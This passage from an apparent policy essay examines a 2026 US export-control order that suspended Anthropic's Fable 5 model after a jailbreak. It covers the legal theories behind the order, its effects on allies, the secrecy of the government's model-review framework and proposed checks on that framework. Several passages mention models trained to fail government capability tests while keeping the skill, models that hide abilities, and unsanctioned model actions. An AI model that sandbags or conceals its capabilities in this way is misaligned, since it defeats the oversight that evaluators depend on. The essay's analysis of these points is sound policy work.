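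According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two questions. The questions are sensible, but a developer has an interest in low scores, so CAISI or another government tester should score any jailbreak that might lead to an order. The scale also leaves out unsanctioned actions, which a model can take without a jailbreak.

### Whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export

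Commerce's letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company, without public consultation, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere.

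Commerce cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither obviously justifies requiring a licence for civilians from allied countries, such as a Canadian accountant.

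Even if a model is a controlled technology, Commerce can require a licence only for exporting it. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the model's parameters would probably count. An ordinary user, however, sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the parameters stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that exchange a release of the model.

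Past practice supports the essay's view. Commerce published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor its source code. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

Commerce could argue that a model differs from ordinary software because rivals can use its answers to distil it, and enough answers might transfer much of what the controls are meant to protect. But under the regulations, releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. So the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat with a model a deemed export either.

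Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than access to the model. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a working exploit might qualify. This theory would fit the security concern much better, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers, which Fable 5's safeguards were already supposed to do. It would justify banning all access only if those safeguards did not work.

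On these arguments, Commerce had a strong case for controlling the parameters, a possible one for dangerous answers and a weak one for everyday use. The customer raised the point in its lawsuit, but Commerce withdrew the letter a week later. A government that wants the power to suspend a model should ask its legislature for it directly, with a standard of evidence and a time limit. That power would also cover models that are dangerous in the hands of the country's own citizens, which export law does not cover.

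### Effects on allied states

SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) pointed out that the letter made no exception for allies. Britain's AISI had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but under the letter's terms its British staff could no longer use the model. Kahn reported that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, contrasted the order with the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China.

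Allies also waited longer to regain access to the more powerful model. The 26 June exemption went to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. When Commerce dropped the licence requirement four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for international Glasswing partners. Foreign power companies and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so the delay gave their attackers more time. It may also have left flaws unfixed in American networks, since a foreign defender who finds a flaw in shared software helps everyone who uses it.

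An allied government therefore has to consider that its critical functions may depend on continued access to American models. If a grid operator uses an agent to watch for intruders, the US government could have that agent switched off without notice. The assessor should ask each operator what would happen then, as with the loss of any other supplier. The operator might keep an older model ready or be able to return to manual work for a few days.

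An open-weight model that runs on the operator's own computers is the surest fallback, because no government can switch it off from abroad. It would be several months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, and many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, which raises other security questions. Allies could also ask Washington to agree in advance to exempt their testing institutes and the operators of their critical functions from any future restriction. The Commerce Department showed on 26 June that it can write such an exemption for American partners, so the remaining obstacle is more political than technical.

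## Checking the government's judgement

The letter that Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026 gave no details of the danger it was meant to prevent, so outsiders could not judge at first whether the decision was sound. Officials may set a threshold in the wrong place, favour one company or punish another. A review with no deadline can keep a harmless model from its users for months. If an agency has too few testers, it can miss a model's dangers and approve it.

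The NSA helps to set the American threshold, and its director decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch a mistake. Staffing is also a concern. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits cyber specialists, had hired only 10 people by the June executive order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many people at the NSA or CAISI can test a model, and the government has not published that number.

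### What the United States keeps secret

Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, requires the benchmarking process to be classified but lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not require the voluntary framework for reviewing models to be secret, but the White House chose to withhold it. In August, officials would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

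On 4 August officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). But a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If so, even the companies that took part may be unable to predict whether the framework covers their next model.

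Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. No release was known as of early December.

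The limits on CAISI are less clear. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 30 June asking it to let CAISI publish again where possible. He pointed out that CAISI's public work had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

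CAISI did publish again, but mainly about Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, is a 21-page report that includes its methods. The agency followed it with work on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In November it published draft guidance on measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user, and invited comments until 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

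NIST's list of CAISI's publications since June includes no assessment of an American model. The reports on Chinese models include American ones only for comparison. The public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which had an interest in reporting a favourable one. The reported instruction could explain why the list includes no assessment of an American model, but so could confidentiality terms in CAISI's agreements with developers.

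### Why secrecy can be justified

A developer that knows the test tasks can train its model for them, on purpose or by accident. OpenAI suspected that this happened by accident with GPT-6 Astra and ExploitBench. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could instead train its model to fail the government's tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Keeping the tasks secret makes both much harder, and keeping the threshold secret stops a developer from aiming just below it.

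Detailed results could also help attackers. Anyone who read that a model can take over a particular make of substation controller would know which model to get and which equipment to look for, perhaps months before operators have replaced it. The NSA's tests may use flaws that nobody has fixed, or knowledge of foreign hacking methods gained by spying. A hostile state could work out from a published benchmark which attacks American defences do not yet stop. Nobody can take such information back once it is out, so a cautious official has good reason to classify too much rather than too little.

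These are strong reasons to hide the test tasks and the detailed results, but not the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review may last, which official signs the decision or how a company can object to it. General descriptions of dangerous capabilities are not very sensitive either, and OpenAI has published its own.

A government can also announce a test but keep its contents private. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST introduced a platform in July for grading models in selected areas, using data that NIST has not released elsewhere.

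### Objections from the left and the right

Smaller developers complain that they have not heard the rules, though their largest competitors have. The framework reportedly exempts open models from review, but Nolan found that some of their developers worry customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, has reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, so the exemption may not last.

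In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules for AI, had already objected in August: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

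Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears too much regulation rather than too little. He told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. People who disagree this much about how strictly to regulate AI are unlikely to be asking for publication just to make the rules stricter or looser, so their shared complaint is more persuasive.

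### Charges of political misuse

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, gives two hypothetical examples of how officials could abuse a secret process. They could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or they could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The Center is a liberal think tank that frequently criticizes the administration.

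Its more concrete evidence is the government's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon has been in conflict with the company since February 2026, after Anthropic tried to negotiate terms for the military's use of its models on classified systems. The administration has fought in federal court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the Pentagon can use to keep a supplier out of its contracts. So when Commerce wrote its letter in June, another part of the government was already in litigation with the company.

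This history makes retaliation a reasonable suspicion, but the public record doesn't establish it. The June order followed a real jailbreak, and Commerce lifted it after Anthropic blocked the technique. That month the White House also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit a release. The Center itself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Written reasons would have helped settle the question and protected the officials if their motives were sound.

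### What AISI publishes and what it withholds

Britain's AISI is much more open. It names the models it tests, gives the number of runs and the computing budget, and describes what went wrong. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), also from AISI, links to the institute's engineering playbook and to guidance it has agreed with institutes in other countries, including the United States.

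AISI disclosed that its Zero Energy range had a router error and that AISI had turned off several Windows protections, so readers know the success rate of 12 in 12 applies to an easier network than AISI intended. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar error, outsiders are unlikely to learn of it, and a developer whose model the NSA designates may have no way to point it out.

UK AISI withholds some information, including many of its test tasks. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI used private benchmarks alongside public ones, and gave the average results of the most cyber-capable American models without naming those models in the text.

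Comparing the NSA with AISI is a little unfair to the NSA. AISI can't designate a model or restrict its release, so developers have less reason to cheat on its tests, and AISI doesn't have to reveal what a spy agency knows. Still, AISI has published results on some of the most capable models available while keeping its tasks private, which shows that a government can disclose part of its assessment.

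### Encryption rules as a precedent

American export controls have combined public thresholds with secret methods for decades. As De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out, the rules for encryption products used published key lengths, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A key is the secret number that scrambles a message, and its length is measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try:

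possible keys = 2^(key length in bits)

An exporter could therefore tell whether the rule applied by counting the bits in its own design, without knowing how good the NSA was at breaking codes.

De Mooy proposes the same division for AI. The government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and a simple screen based on computing power or capability. It would keep the detailed tests classified. A published category might be the ability to take over a defended company network without human help. A developer could test for that itself and make a fair guess at what the government would conclude.

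The guess would sometimes be wrong, because a model's hacking ability can't be read from its design the way an encryption product's key length can. The NSA might also draw out more of that ability than the developer did. But publishing the category would not make the threshold much easier to evade. If a developer trained a model to actually lose the listed ability, the government would have what it wanted. The danger is a model that only hides the ability, which the secret test tasks are meant to detect.

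### Which checks would have changed the June order

The proposals for checking the government's judgement differ a lot in what they would have done for Anthropic and its customers in June 2026.

| Check | Probable effect on the June order |
|---|---|
| Published categories of dangerous capability | Little, because Commerce acted over a gap in the safeguards and used export law |
| Written reasons | Large, if Commerce had to give them within days |
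| Time limit | None at 30 days; a seven-day limit would have forced a fresh decision by 19 June |
| Appeal | Large only if somebody could decide it within days |
| Reports to Congress | Little at the time, more for later cases |
| Outside assessors | Large, if they were ready to start at once |

**Written reasons.** De Mooy wants the government to give a developer its evidence, reasoning and standard of review, with narrow redactions for national security, and to explain what the developer must do to end the restriction. In June, Anthropic at first had only verbal evidence. A written description of the jailbreak would have let it start comparing Fable 5 with weaker models that weekend. A requirement for written reasons would also have made Commerce explain why a permanent resident could use the model but a British government tester could not. In an emergency, an agency could act first and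 send its reasons within two days.

De Mooy proposes a maximum period for a review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its grounds. This protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. A developer could also gain by answering questions slowly. It would be safer to pause the review period whenever the developer fails to provide the access it agreed to, and to allow one short extension if a senior official justifies it in writing.

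**Appeal.** The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court (section 5(c)). The customer who sued in June relied on other law, but ordinary litigation is too slow for a product that may be out of date in six months. De Mooy suggests an appeal to another government authority. Such an appeal could work if the authority's members had security clearances, technical help and their own deadline.

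The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards behind the NSA's decisions. Officials would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they rely on government funding, and in a case involving Anthropic they would be working for the Pentagon while it was fighting the company in court.

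A second assessor also needs its own methods to be useful. Suppose each of two teams has a hypothetical 20% chance of misjudging a model. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second team only reruns the first team's benchmark, it will repeat any mistake in that benchmark, and the chance that both are wrong may stay close to 20%. In June an independent team could have checked Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak added nothing new. The Federation's proposal covers the NSA's benchmark but not jailbreaks, so it would have to be broader to help in such a case.

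**Reports to Congress.** De Mooy also asks for yearly public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, with a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress if the agency fails to report. Even a small number of reviews could reveal a pattern. Suppose officials review eight models in a year, four of them from one company, and delay only those four. If they had chosen four models to delay at random, the chance of choosing exactly that company's four would be 1 in 70. The company's models might be more dangerous than the others, but Congress would have good reason to ask for the files.

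None of these checks would have helped in June if they had covered only reviews under Executive Order 14409, because Commerce used a different law. The Center for American Progress avoids this gap by asking for disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override whichever legal power the government uses. Written reasons within days and a quick independent test would probably have shortened the shutdown most, and the government could adopt both without revealing classified test tasks.

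### What Congress has done

Congress had not enacted any of these checks by early December 2026. Several senators have written to the administration for information about the framework, and members have proposed several bills. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan that the work belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to tell congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. The Center for American Progress also cites an AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to set rules for restricting a model.

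Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the June order, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the whole review system, and argues that they should be the new Congress's top priority if the outgoing Congress has not held them. A new law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. But committees can demand the framework and question the officials who apply it without a new law, and members can review classified material in closed session.
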